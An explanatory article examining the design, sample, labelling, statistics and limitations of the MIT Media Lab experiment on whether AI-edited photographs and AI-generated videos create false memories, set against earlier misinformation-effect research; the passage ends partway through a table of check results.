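# How the MIT Media Lab tested whether AI-altered pictures create false memories: the design of the 200-person experiment

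## The study and the research method it builds on

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and their colleagues tested whether pictures altered with artificial intelligence (AI) change what people remember of the originals. Two hundred people looked at 24 photographs, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then viewed a second set of images. The control group saw the same photographs again. The others saw a set that included AI-edited photographs, short AI-generated videos made from the unedited photographs, or AI-generated videos made from the edited set. Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs. On the 12 photographs that had an edited version, people who had watched videos made from the edited set gave about twice as many wrong answers as the control group.

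### Publication and press coverage

Three of the five authors, Pat Pataranutaporn, Samantha Chan and Pattie Maes, worked at the Media Lab. Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok was at the University of the Thai Chamber of Commerce in Bangkok, and Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist known for her research on false memories, was at the University of California, Irvine. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) first reported the experiment in *Synthetic Human Memories*, a preprint (a paper released before formal publication) from September 2024. The final version, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), came out on 25 April 2025 at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference held that year in Yokohama. Both versions' abstracts give the same sample, groups and headline figures.

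The experiment was about two years old when the Washington Post wrote about it on 15 October 2026, in an article on AI and false memories for which Maes gave an interview. Other outlets repeated the story within days. Yildirim (2026) retold it for the technology site Gizmodo in *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say*, and Montoro (2026) retold it for the Spanish-language news site Infobae in *Un experimento del MIT demuestra cómo la IA puede manipular lo que recordamos*. Neither article dated the research. Leong (2026) called it a "recent MIT study" in *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence*.

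New Scientist reported on the study on 26 September 2024, according to the MIT Media Lab. In a passage from that report quoted by MIT News, Chan worries about cases where "the user isn't aware" of the alteration. In August 2025 Bloomberg ran a column by Flam, *AI doesn't just lie — it can make you believe it*, about the team's memory experiments, which are the picture study and two that used chatbots.

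Pataranutaporn's team edited the photographs with the AI functions of Adobe Photoshop and animated them with Dream Machine, a Luma program that turns still images into video. The clips lasted five seconds. For a few photographs, the program worked poorly until the researchers added written prompts. Because the team used 2024 software, the results don't measure how newer generators would affect people's answers, and it would be a guess to say that more convincing video misleads more people.

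The retellings also simplified the experiment, and in one place reversed it. Yildirim and Montoro both described two groups, one that saw the same photographs again and one that saw altered versions. There were actually four groups, two of which watched videos that the retellings left out. The doubling of wrong answers occurred among people who watched animated edits (videos made from the AI-edited photographs). People who saw edited stills, the same AI-edited photographs without motion, gave 1.67 times as many wrong answers as the control group. The other video group watched animated originals, which software made by adding motion to the unedited photographs.

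The photographs included everyday scenes, politicians shaking hands with other leaders and a portrait of a NASA astronaut. Montoro called the photographs everyday ones and gave a wedding, a street and a race as examples. The main results rest on the 12 critical pictures, which had AI-edited versions. Pataranutaporn and colleagues classed only four of these as daily life, with four as news and four as documentary or archive material.

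Montoro's press account reverses the climate edit, saying that signs of climate change were digitally added to the altered versions. The paper instead describes "removing the ice melt", which fits a memory question that asked whether people remembered all the land being covered by snow, with no ocean water. A person misled by the edited picture would wrongly agree. The edit could therefore lead people to forget a sign of warming, rather than imagine one as the press account suggests.

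Pataranutaporn and colleagues call their work one of the first studies of generative AI editing and false memory, which seems fair. They also believe it is the first on manipulated video, but their own reference list includes a 2021 article by Gillian Murphy and Emma Flynn titled *Deepfake false memories*. They distinguish deepfakes, which they describe as wholly fabricated and often malicious, from AI edits, which change details in an existing picture. Their claim to be first could hold for videos made from edited photographs, but not for manipulated video in general.

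### False memory and the misinformation effect

In psychology, a false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen or that happened differently. The term covers both large and small errors. In the 1995 "Lost in the Mall" experiment, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell led a quarter of participants to report a childhood episode of getting lost in a shopping mall that had never happened. In a larger replication published in 2023, the share was 35%. The picture study concerned far smaller errors, about whether a bride was smiling, whether a military vehicle was in the scene, or whether there was a sign on the street. The participants had no personal connection with what the pictures showed.

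Pataranutaporn and colleagues counted any wrong answer about an original picture as a false memory, a looser use of the term than the definition suggests. People could answer "unsure", which must have prevented some guesses, but a wrong guess still counted the same as a clear, mistaken memory. The control group, which had seen only the true photographs, also made mistakes, a little over two in 12. Only wrong answers beyond that level can be evidence that the altered pictures had an effect.

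Psychologists call this excess the misinformation effect, the fall in accuracy about an event after a person encounters misleading information about it. Because the effect is a difference between people who were misled and people who were not, no single answer can show it. *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation* (2021), a paper on how to make witnesses more resistant to misinformation, defines the effect more narrowly, as a witness including in testimony some information that came from a source other than the event. The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but a witness who is only left in doubt by a misleading question can become less accurate without repeating the false detail.

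### The three-stage method

Researchers usually measure the effect in three stages. Participants see an event, receive misleading information about it, and then take a test on the event. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* (2024), a systematic review, treats these stages as essential and finds that the materials used in them vary widely. The event can be a film clip, slides, a sound recording or a text. The misleading detail can appear in a written summary, in the premise of a question, or in conversation with an accomplice of the researchers.

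Loftus came to the method by studying how questions are worded. In 1974, she and John Palmer reported that people who had watched a film of a car accident estimated the cars' speed differently depending on whether the question used a verb such as "smashed" or "contacted".

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) reports the experiment that became the model for later work. Across five experiments and a pilot study, 1,242 people saw slides of an accident between a car and a pedestrian, then received information that was consistent with the slides, misleading or irrelevant. In the best-known example, the slides showed a stop sign, but misled participants were then told that the driver had passed a yield sign. In the test, they had to decide which sign they had seen in the slides. Misleading information made people less accurate, both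 when they chose between two alternatives and when they answered yes or no. FORRT's entry for the paper in an atlas of replications records a successful replication by Wiechert and colleagues in 2025, in which misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than controls.

The picture study follows the same sequence.

| Stage | Loftus and colleagues | Pataranutaporn and colleagues |
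|---|---|---|
| Seeing the event | Slides of a road accident with a stop sign | 24 original photographs |
| Misleading information | A verbal reference to a yield sign | A second set of pictures, edited or animated with AI |
| Test on the event | A choice between stop sign and yield sign, or a yes-no question | Questions about details of the originals, with the answers agree, disagree and unsure |

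Participants play Pac-Man between the first two stages. The game is a filler task, an unrelated activity that keeps them from simply holding the pictures in mind until the next stage.

The MIT experiment closely resembles the 1978 one but differs most in its second stage. In 1978, words interfered with the memory of a picture, whereas in the MIT experiment the interference came from a second, nearly identical picture shown only minutes after the first. A participant might remember a military vehicle correctly but be wrong about which of the two sets it was in. Psychologists call this source confusion. It is a milder failure than an altered memory of the first photograph, but both produce the same wrong answer.

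A misleading question hides its false detail in something the witness takes for granted, whereas the MIT participants received some warning. They read at the start that they would see a set of images and then "filtered" versions of them, and a label on the second set called the images AI-enhanced. They did not learn which details had changed. One would expect the notice to make people more careful, so an effect that appears despite it is, if anything, more striking. But because everyone saw the label, the experiment cannot show how people would have answered without it.

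The control group corresponds to the people in the 1978 study who received consistent information. Its members also saw a second set of pictures, which showed them the correct details again. This may have helped their memory, so the gap between them and the other groups may reflect that help as well as any harm from the edits.

Comparing separate groups of people is less common in this field. Of the studies in *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, two compared groups, while seven misled each participant about some details but not others, varying the details from person to person, so that everybody served as their own comparison. One of the two group studies, by Tomes and Katz, also used 12 misleading items, and checked each against the control group's accuracy on the same item. Only seven of the 12 had misled people significantly, and the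 main analysis kept only those. An average over a dozen items can evidently hide considerable differences between them.

### The four research questions

What Pataranutaporn and colleagues wanted to add to this tradition was scale. Earlier experiments with doctored pictures depended on researchers who edited the images by hand, and often on interviewers who gained the participants' trust and guided them. AI can take over much of that labour. Phones already do some of it unprompted: Google's "Best Take", for instance, combines the best parts of several shots into one. The authors therefore left the interviewer out, had people flip through pictures on a screen, and asked:

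1. How far do AI-edited images influence people's memories of the original scene, compared with a control group that sees unedited images?
2. Does turning images into AI-generated videos make false memories more numerous, or make people more confident in them, compared with edited stills and with the control group?
3. How do different kinds of edit, to objects, people or the environment, affect the severity of false memories?
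4. Which personal factors, among them familiarity with AI filters, confidence in one's own memory, scepticism, age, gender and education, change how often and how severely people misremember?

The experiment provides stronger evidence on some of these questions than on others. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see originals, edited stills or videos, so a difference between the groups is good evidence of what editing and animation do. The edits to people and to landscapes were made to different photographs, and some photographs are harder to remember than others even without edits, so a difference between the two kinds of edit could come from the photographs. The researchers could not assign age or scepticism, so a link between either and the number of wrong answers could have some other cause.

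## The participants and the session, step by step

### The sample

The 200 participants all lived in the United States and signed up through CloudResearch, a company that finds people for online studies. Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited women and men in equal numbers. Ages ranged from 20 to 73, with a mean of 38 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 12.25 years. The preprint's table of personal factors has a line for people who gave their gender as "other", so the self-reported split can't have been exactly 100 and 100. The estimate in that line is so imprecise that it probably rests on one person.

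The preprint describes four groups of 50, but its averages fit slightly different sizes. The control group averaged 2.265 wrong answers, which matches 111 wrong answers among 49 people but no whole number of wrong answers among 50. The same arithmetic gives 51 people in the group that saw edited stills. The imbalance is too small to matter. The four groups still add up to 200, so the researchers either kept everyone they recruited or counted only the people they kept.

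Participants took two attention checks, but the preprint doesn't report how many people failed them or what happened to those who did. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, also recruited Americans through CloudResearch for two of their experiments. They excluded 47 of 222 people from one and 63 of 338 from the other, mostly for failing a question about the video they had just watched. If a similar share of inattentive people stayed in the picture study, their answers would have added errors to every group and blurred the differences between groups.

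People also choose to join such panels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a British experiment on labels for AI-written text, explains that random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of an effect within the sample, but the effect may be larger or smaller in other kinds of people. The MIT experiment found a doubling of wrong answers among these 200 Americans, and the figure for the general public could differ.

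### One participant's session

The whole session ran in Qualtrics, an online survey program. Participants first signed a consent form disclosing that the study might involve deception, then read a short introduction and passed the first attention check.

Participants then viewed the 24 original pictures for two minutes in total, an average of five seconds each. They moved through the set at their own pace, much as they would on Instagram, and could go back to earlier pictures until they finished, but not afterward. One person might have spent 15 seconds on the wedding and one second on the street. The preprint doesn't give viewing times for individual pictures. Those times matter because someone who barely looked at a photograph has little memory of it for an edit to distort. If that person later describes the edited version, they are filling a gap with the only version they took in.

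The four groups parted ways only after the two minutes of Pac-Man, so everyone had seen the originals under the same conditions.

The second set also had 24 items, either stills or five-second clips depending on the group. The preprint doesn't give a time limit for this stage or report how long people took. Watching every clip once would have taken two minutes, while someone viewing stills could have finished much sooner. Some of the difference between clips and stills might therefore come from longer exposure to the false details rather than from motion.

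Participants then completed a second attention check, followed by the memory test, which had one question and one confidence rating for each picture. Finally, they answered questions about their age, gender, education and any technical problems, and about their familiarity with AI filters, their memory and their scepticism. Because these questions came last, they couldn't reveal the study's purpose before the test. However, participants rated their own memory just after answering 24 questions that tested it, which may have affected their ratings.

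### The cover story

The researchers told participants that they would see "filtered" pictures and give "feedback" on the filter. They did not mention the memory test, because people who expect a test try to memorise details. Few people do that when scrolling through pictures on a phone, which is the everyday viewing the researchers wanted to imitate.

The filter story could have made participants more or less likely to notice the edits. People asked to judge a filter have good reason to compare before and after, and might well notice that a uniform has disappeared. But "filter" suggests warmer colours or smoother skin, so participants may have been looking for the wrong sort of change. The preprint reports no question about whether they noticed any edits, so it is hard to tell which effect was stronger.

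### The "AI-enhanced" label

The preprint gives the label on the second set as "enhanced image" in one place and "AI-enhanced image" in another. The label was untrue for the control group, whose photographs were the originals. But because every group saw the label, it cannot explain why one group made more mistakes than another.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues wanted to find out how well such labels work, since social media platforms have begun to use them. They conclude that false memories increased despite the labels, and that passive labels alone may not be enough. Their data support this, but the label could still have helped. People who saw edited stills gave about 3.8 wrong answers out of 12, and the experiment had no unlabelled group to show whether they would have given more without the label.

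An experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky shows what researchers can miss when they leave out a comparison group. Participants watched a deepfake in which a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The average rating was 2.14 among people who had received no warning, 0.62 among people the researchers had told that the video was a deepfake, and −0.29 in a control group that couldn't hear the confession over the noise of a slot machine. With only the warned and control groups, the researchers could have correctly concluded that the video still influenced people despite the warning, but they would have missed that the warning removed about three-fifths of the influence.

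A larger British experiment found the same pattern. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician of being the driver. A warning lowered their ratings of his guilt, but the ratings remained higher than those from people who never saw the video.

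Both experiments measured judgements of guilt, and a person can dismiss a video as evidence yet still misremember what they saw. But research on memory supports a similar conclusion. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* reports that many kinds of warning reliably reduce the misinformation effect, including a plain statement that misinformation may be present. A clear warning would probably help at least somewhat with edited photographs too.

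"AI-enhanced" may not be a clear warning. Spearing and colleagues told people that the content of the video was "likely to be false", whereas "enhanced" sounds like an improvement. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI images, describes earlier research in which people understood "AI Generated" as a statement about how content was made, but took "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. The MIT label is closer to "AI Generated". Chan, one of the MIT study's authors, has suggested a blunter tag, "this was a doctored photo", in remarks quoted by MIT News, but her experiment didn't test a tag like that.

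The preprint on the picture study reports no check that participants noticed or believed the label. Flam therefore went a little too far, for this study, when she wrote in her column that the manipulation works even when people know they are looking at AI-generated material. Clark and Lewandowsky did ask participants whether they thought the deepfake was fake, and found that it influenced even those who did.

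The "AI-enhanced" label may also have made the control group trust their real photographs less. When Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a real video of the confession, a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49. The second viewing may therefore have helped the control group less than it would have with unlabelled photographs.

### The short delay

If participants spent about two minutes on the second set, they reached the first question roughly four minutes after they last saw the originals. So the experiment measures errors people make within minutes, and it can't show whether those errors would have faded by the next day. Pataranutaporn and colleagues list this among its limitations.

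Other experiments give some reason to expect that the false memories would last. In the same team's study of chatbots that interviewed witnesses, the AI chatbot caused as many false memories on a test a week later as on the immediate test, according to the MIT Media Lab. *Visual memory*, a review, notes that the wording of Loftus and Palmer's questions about car crashes still affected what people reported after a week. But both studies used words to mislead people about a film of a single dramatic event, and memories of two dozen unrelated photographs might fade differently.

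The delay between the originals and the edits was also short, at two minutes. The preprint opens with an illustration of someone who returns to an edited photograph long afterwards, having forgotten that it was edited. By then, the memory of the real event would be much weaker than it was after two minutes. In their 1978 experiments, Loftus, Miller and Burns found that misleading information distorted memory more when it came just before the test than when it came right after the event. That suggests the picture study may understate what edits do to old memories. But people know far more about their own wedding than about a stranger's, and that knowledge could protect them, so I would not extrapolate in either direction.

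A longer gap is feasible. In an experiment by Georgetown University and the University of Washington, participants watched a video of a road accident and read a misleading AI summary a day later, according to Monavista Daily's *Искусственный интеллект меняет восприятие памяти человека* (2026).

### Answers from home and guesses about the purpose

Nobody supervised the participants, so they could look away, answer a message or, in principle, take a screenshot of the originals. Attention checks catch only the worst lapses. Most such behaviour would have been about equally common in every group, so it would not produce a difference between them. But clips that stuttered or failed to load would have affected only the two video groups, and so could have produced one. The closing questionnaire asked about technical problems, but the preprint doesn't report the answers.

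Some participants may also have guessed what the study was about. The consent form mentioned deception, the label suggested that images might have been altered, and the test then covered small details of the originals. Psychologists call clues to what researchers hope to find "demand characteristics." A participant who wanted to help might have reported the edited version on purpose.

Suspicion could also have made people more careful about which set a detail came from, and the evidence favours this second possibility. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* describes experiments in which researchers revealed the real purpose partway through, and lists this among the most effective ways to reduce the misinformation effect. If participants who guessed the purpose reacted in the same way, the picture study would underestimate the effect of the edits.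 Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because people who saw edited pictures had more clues to the purpose than the control group, whose pictures were unchanged.

To limit demand characteristics, Spearing and colleagues asked five distracting questions before the three that mattered. In the picture study, participants similarly answered 12 questions about photographs that had no edited version. The researchers included those photographs to check that the groups were alike, but the extra questions would also have made the study's purpose harder to guess.

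### Deception and the choice of content

An institutional review board, a committee that vets research on people, approved the experiment. Participants agreed in advance that they might be deceived, without learning how, which is common when full disclosure would spoil a study.

Researchers usually explain the deception in a debriefing. Clark and Lewandowsky wrote a separate debriefing for people they had wrongly told that a real video was fake. The control group in the picture study was in a similar position, but the preprint doesn't describe a debriefing for any participants.

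It is uncertain how much a debriefing can undo. *Debriefing works* reports that debriefing retracted misinformation after a study of fake news. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, however, researchers used doctored videos to persuade people that they had done things they hadn't. A debriefing a few hours later greatly reduced the belief but left mental images that still felt like memories. A lingering image of an unsmiling bride does little harm, but some other pictures could do more.

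Pataranutaporn and colleagues avoided edits that could damage someone's reputation, left out extremist content, and say they used political figures from countries with little impact on American politics. They give a fake video of a president committing a crime as an example of what they wouldn't show. The rule about political figures seems to have had an exception, since one test question was whether people remembered seeing "only one former US president".

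These precautions were sensible, but they limit what the results cover. The edits changed details that few participants had reason to care about. A shocking fake might be more likely to create a false memory because it is memorable, or less likely because people doubt it, and an experiment with mild edits can't show which.

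## The photographs and how AI altered them

### The 24 photographs

Pataranutaporn and colleagues chose all 24 photographs from copyright-free images. They don't explain in their preprint why they picked these photographs, or why they edited the 12 critical ones and not the other 12.

The critical pictures are split evenly into three types. Daily-life pictures show everyday scenes, activities and objects. News pictures show subjects such as sports events and political figures. Documentary and archive pictures show historical events and people, cultures, or natural phenomena. The preprint doesn't list the pictures by type, and some, such as one of a running race, could be classed as either daily life or news.

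The preprint lists all 24 test questions, which give some idea of the other pictures in the set. The subjects include a boat, a flag, coffee mugs on a table, a boy using a smartphone, and men in hazmat suits walking with a suitcase. The list doesn't show which questions are about critical pictures. The question about the bride's smile matches a known edit, but the boat picture could belong to either half of the set.

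### What the edits changed

The preprint sorts the edits into three kinds and gives three examples of each.

| Kind of edit | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| People | Facial features, race or ethnicity, body shape or posture | Changing a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity, and the gender of someone in a group |
| Objects | Adding, removing or changing things in the scene | Adding a military vehicle, removing military uniforms, adding a stop sign |
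| Environment | Background, lighting, weather or buildings | Removing melted ice, changing the time of day, changing the background |

That makes nine edits for 12 critical pictures. The preprint reports the percentage of questions people got wrong for each kind of edit. Those percentages give whole numbers of wrong answers if each kind covers three pictures, but not if it covers four. The comparison between kinds therefore seems to leave out three critical pictures, and the preprint doesn't describe how the researchers altered them.

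The kinds of edit also overlap more than the table suggests. Removing a man's uniform counts as a change to an object, but it also makes him look like a different sort of person. The edits vary in size too. The preprint calls them "subtle", which describes the change to the bride's expression better than it describes a new background. Some edits also change a picture's meaning much more than others. A stop sign (the object that participants in the 1978 experiment forgot after being misled) hardly changes the meaning of a street scene, while a military vehicle can make an ordinary place look dangerous.

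Some edits added things and others removed them, but even a removal put something new in the picture. When the melted ice was removed, snow had to cover the place where the water had been, and a man without a uniform had to wear something else. A participant who saw one of these edits therefore saw a specific, false alternative to the missing detail.

### From photograph to edit to video

The preprint names the editing tool only as "Adobe Photoshop AI". Photoshop's main AI editing feature, Generative Fill, works on an area that the user selects. The user can type a description of what should go there or leave it blank. An image model then generates versions of the area that match the surrounding light, colour and perspective, and the user picks the one that looks best.

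A person therefore still makes most of the decisions, which can include selecting from several attempts. For *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (2026), researchers falsified real laboratory pictures by giving ChatGPT Images 2.0 plain-language instructions, with no retouching by hand. They needed five to ten attempts per picture on average and threw away the failures. Pataranutaporn and colleagues don't report their instructions to Photoshop, how many attempts they made, or whether they gave up on any edits.

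Much of the concern in the preprint is about automatic editing. Its opening illustration includes a phone filter that misclassifies bystanders as background and deletes them from what may be a crime scene. In the experiment, however, the researchers chose what to change in each photograph, used AI to make the change, and wrote a question about it. The results therefore don't show how often a phone's automatic edits would alter a detail that someone later needs to remember.

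The team then used Dream Machine to turn both full sets of 24 images into video clips, so people in the video groups saw even the 12 "unedited" photographs in motion. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the program could generate clips of up to five seconds, or 120 frames, in as little as two minutes. The photograph supplies the content of one frame, and the software has to generate the rest.

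A photograph doesn't show what happened a second later, what was behind the people in it, or what lay outside the frame. The generator has to produce the other side of the bride's face if she turns her head, or more of the street if the view moves along it. It fills these gaps with what is likely, based on the videos it was trained on. For most of the photographs, the researchers gave no prompt, so the software also determined the movement.

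Even an AI-generated video of an unedited photograph contains details that weren't in the photograph. The Decoder lists obvious mistakes, such as objects that change as they move, badly rendered text, and figures that briefly grow a second head. Less obvious changes could be worse for a memory experiment. If the bride's smile fades halfway through a clip, a participant might reasonably doubt whether she was smiling in the original, although nobody edited her face. The preprint doesn't report whether the researchers checked the clips for changes to the details they planned to ask about.

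There is some evidence that this wasn't a large problem. The four groups made about the same number of mistakes on the 12 photographs without an edited version, although two of the groups had watched those photographs as videos. Animation alone evidently didn't harm memory for those details much. It could still have harmed memory for the critical pictures, where a single bad clip would affect everyone in the group.

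The clips shown to the two video groups also differed in more than the edits. The generator made one clip from the original photograph and another from the edited one, and such programs rarely produce the same movement twice. In the edited clip of a street, the camera may have moved in a different direction, or a passer-by may have done something else.

### What is specific to AI

Psychologists were misleading people with doctored photographs long before image generators existed. In the best-known experiment, from 2002, Kimberley Wade and three colleagues asked the relatives of 20 students for childhood photographs. The researchers used Photoshop to cut each student and a family member out of one picture and paste them into the basket of a hot-air balloon. None of the students had ever ridden in a balloon. Over one to two weeks, the team interviewed each student three times about three real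 childhood events and the false balloon ride, and gave them exercises in imagining the events they couldn't recall.

No student reported a memory of the ride on first seeing the picture. By the end of the first interview, seven had at least a partial memory of it. By the last interview, ten did, and four of those memories were clear. Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues later repeated the experiment in Scandinavia, in *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, and nearly half of their participants claimed to remember the fake event. Both results are shares of people who came to remember an entire event, so they can't be compared directly with the MIT experiment, where people got 39% of questions about details wrong after watching animated edits.

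The hand-made edits closest to MIT's are in Nash's *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*. A professional graphic artist altered a photograph of the 2012 Olympic torch relay, adding riot police and protesters' placards and changing the runner's expression from jubilant to worried. People who saw the doctored picture gave higher estimates of the share of protesters in the crowd than people who saw the real one. Two further experiments, with a doctored photograph of the 2011 royal wedding, had the same result.

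Pataranutaporn and colleagues had no group that saw hand-edited pictures, so their experiment shows that AI edits mislead people, but not that they mislead people more than an artist's edits would. Testing that would have required an artist to make the same 12 changes by hand and another 50 or so people to look at them. In *Actually, a picture is worth less than 45 words*, Garry and Wade made a similar comparison by giving people either the fake photograph of the balloon ride or a written account of it. The written account produced more false memories.

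There is also reason to doubt that they would, because a participant sees only the finished picture. If an artist and an AI tool add the same military vehicle in the same place, it is hard to see how the vehicle's origin could affect memory, unless a label such as "AI-enhanced" changes how people look at it. AI could make a difference by producing more convincing pictures, producing them more cheaply, or producing things that artists can't easily make.

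Nash also had the artist make deliberately bad versions of the wedding photograph, with objects of the wrong size and colour and a police motorcycle that had no front wheel. Volunteers rated how convincing each version was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first round, the genuine photograph averaged 5.90, the good fake 4.55 and the bad fake 2.55. Surprisingly, the bad fakes raised estimates of the number of protesters about as much as the good ones did. In the combined data, unconvincing pictures had a slightly weaker effect, but the difference could have been due to chance.

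MIT's participants had just seen the original photographs, so a missing wheel might alert them more than it would Nash's participants, who were judging an event they half remembered from the news. Still, Nash's results count against the idea that realism explains most of the effect. The MIT preprint can't settle the matter because it reports no test of how realistic the edits looked. *Effects of a Semantically Irrelevant Virtual Reality Experience on Memory and Emotion* (2026), a memory experiment that used fake pictures from Adobe's Firefly generator, also reports no such test and acknowledges the gap.

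A much stronger argument is that altered pictures now take far less work to make. Wade's team had to make a separate composite for every student, and Wade took Photoshop lessons to do it. The work now takes "a few mouse clicks", according to the virtual reality study. Even if an AI edit is no more misleading than an artist's, people will see far more AI edits.

AI makes the most difference with video. Researchers had doctored video before, but they needed existing footage. Dream Machine needed only a photograph, and an artist would need a long time to turn one into a believable five-second scene by hand. The tools have also improved since the experiment. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same lab, describes current video models as producing footage that closely resembles real scenes.

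Genuine photographs can also mislead. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which people heard about a made-up school incident involving slime. Of those who heard only the description, 23% formed a false memory of the incident, compared with 65% of those who also received a real class photograph from the year it supposedly happened.

### Twelve pictures as a sample

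Everyone who saw edits saw the same 12. The comparison between groups is still fair, because the control group answered the same questions about the same photographs, and a picture that was hard to remember was hard for everybody. But it is difficult to apply the result to other pictures.

The researchers' main tests use each person's total over the 12 pictures. They show that the difference between groups would very probably appear again with new people and the same pictures. They can't show what would happen with new pictures, and recruiting more participants would only measure the effect of these 12 edits more precisely.

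Suppose, for illustration, that edits raise the share of wrong answers by an average of 20 percentage points, about what the experiment found for animated edits, and that the effect varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 20 points. With only 12 pictures, the standard error of the average is 20 divided by the square root of 12, or nearly 6 points. Even with unlimited participants, a 95% confidence interval for the average effect across all such pictures would run from about 7 to 33 points. That interval excludes zero, but the true effect could be about a third of the published size or more than one and a half times as large.

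The effect seems to vary between pictures. The comparison of edits covered nine pictures, and subtracting their results from the totals gives the results for the other three. On the nine, 15% of the control group's answers were wrong, compared with 38% among people who watched animated edits. On the other three, the figures were 31% and 39%, a difference small enough to be chance. The reported doubling therefore combines a much larger increase on the nine pictures with a small one, or none, on the other three.

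Earlier studies of doctored photographs also had mixed results. In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed Italians altered pictures of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest and a 2003 protest in Rome. People who saw the altered Rome picture recalled more confrontation, damage and injuries. Nash counted significant effects in 16 of that study's 27 tests. He used the same method with different pictures and similar questions, and found significant effects in only eight of 28 tests.

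Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge that 24 images may be too few to represent AI-generated content. The main results involve only 12, all of them other people's pictures. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied people who edited their own pictures with generative AI, and found that the editing itself became a way of remembering. Someone who has chosen an edit knows what changed, at least at first, and the MIT team suggests testing whether that makes a difference.

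The team could have doubled the number of critical pictures without recruiting more people by editing all 24 photographs. Half the participants in each editing group would have seen one set of 12 edits, and half would have seen the other. Every photograph would then have appeared both with and without its edit, and the team would have seen which edits misled people.

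## The four groups and what each comparison shows

Everyone who saw edits saw the same 12, so the main evidence comes from comparing people who saw different second sets. Pataranutaporn and colleagues varied whether these sets included AI edits and whether they showed stills or videos. This gave four groups, in what is known as a two-by-two design.

| | Stills | Five-second videos |
|---|---|---|
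| No edits | Control group | Animated originals |
| 12 of 24 pictures edited | Edited stills | Animated edits |

Each group had about 50 people, all of whom saw the "AI-enhanced" label.

### Random assignment

The researchers assigned people to the groups at random. If participants had chosen their own groups, younger people might have preferred the videos. Younger participants in this study gave slightly more wrong answers, so the video groups would then have done worse even if videos had no effect on memory. With random assignment, the group a person joins doesn't depend on their age, eyesight, patience, or any trait the researchers didn't think to measure.

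Some imbalance remains by chance, but it is usually small. Given the spread of ages in this sample, the average ages of two groups of 50 would normally differ by less than five years. In the team's statistical model of personal factors, each extra year of age went with 0.031 fewer wrong answers. A five-year difference would therefore change a group's average by about 0.15 wrong answers, whereas people who watched animated edits gave 2.4 more wrong answers than the control group.

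Random assignment tends to make groups similar at the start of a study, but dropouts can make them differ by the end. If slow-loading clips led impatient people to quit, those left in the video groups would have been more patient, on average, than people in the other two groups. Pataranutaporn and colleagues don't report how many people dropped out of each group.

### What each comparison isolates

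Two groups in the same row or column of the table differ in only one of the two choices. The four useful comparisons this allows are shown here with the difference in wrong answers on the 12 critical pictures.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Gap in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Control group and edited stills | Editing, when people see stills | 12.5 percentage points |
| Animated originals and animated edits | Editing, when people see videos | 15.0 percentage points |
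| Control group and animated originals | Animation, without edits | 4.8 percentage points |
| Edited stills and animated edits | Animation, with edits | 7.3 percentage points |

Both editing gaps are statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce gaps so large. Seeing edits rather than originals therefore led to more wrong answers in both formats.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues don't list either gap between stills and their animated versions among the significant differences in wrong answers. They write that videos of edited pictures had the strongest effect. That is true of the averages, but their test of wrong answers doesn't establish that these videos misled people more than edited stills did. The evidence from right answers is better, because people who watched these videos gave about 1.2 fewer right answers than people who saw edited stills, a significant difference.

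The two-by-two design also allows a more sensitive test of animation's effect, which the preprint doesn't include. Each comparison between animated and still pictures uses only half the participants, but averaging the two differences uses all 200. The average difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11 points, calculated from the published standard deviations. So animation probably increased wrong answers on the critical pictures, though by less than half as much as editing, which added an average of 14 points.

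Researchers often use this design to find out whether one factor strengthens another. Editing added 12.5 points in stills and 15 in videos. That 2.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so animation may have made the edits more misleading, or it could just as well have added a few mistakes whether or not a picture was edited.

The headline doubling, a ratio of 2.05, comes from comparing two groups in opposite corners of the first table. These groups differ in both editing and animation, so the ratio doesn't show how much each contributed. The other two groups provide a rough estimate. Editing accounts for 63% of the total gap of about 20 points if its effect is measured in stills, or 76% if measured in videos.

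### The check on the 12 unedited pictures

One group might still, by chance, have had worse memories than the others or taken the task less seriously. To check for this, Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared the groups on the 12 photographs that had no edited version. Every group had seen these photographs twice without edits, although the video groups saw them in motion the second time, so the groups should have done about equally well.

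The team used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the participants on a measure and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. The test produces a number, H, which grows as the groups differ more. With four groups, H averages about 3 if the groups differ only by chance, and it has to exceed 7.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The P-value is the probability of getting an H at least as large as the one observed if the groups differ only by chance.

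| Measure on the 12 unedited pictures | H | P |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong answers | 1.359 | 0.715 |
| Number of "unsure" answers | 1.961 | 0.581 |
| Number of right answers | 0.502 | 0.918 |
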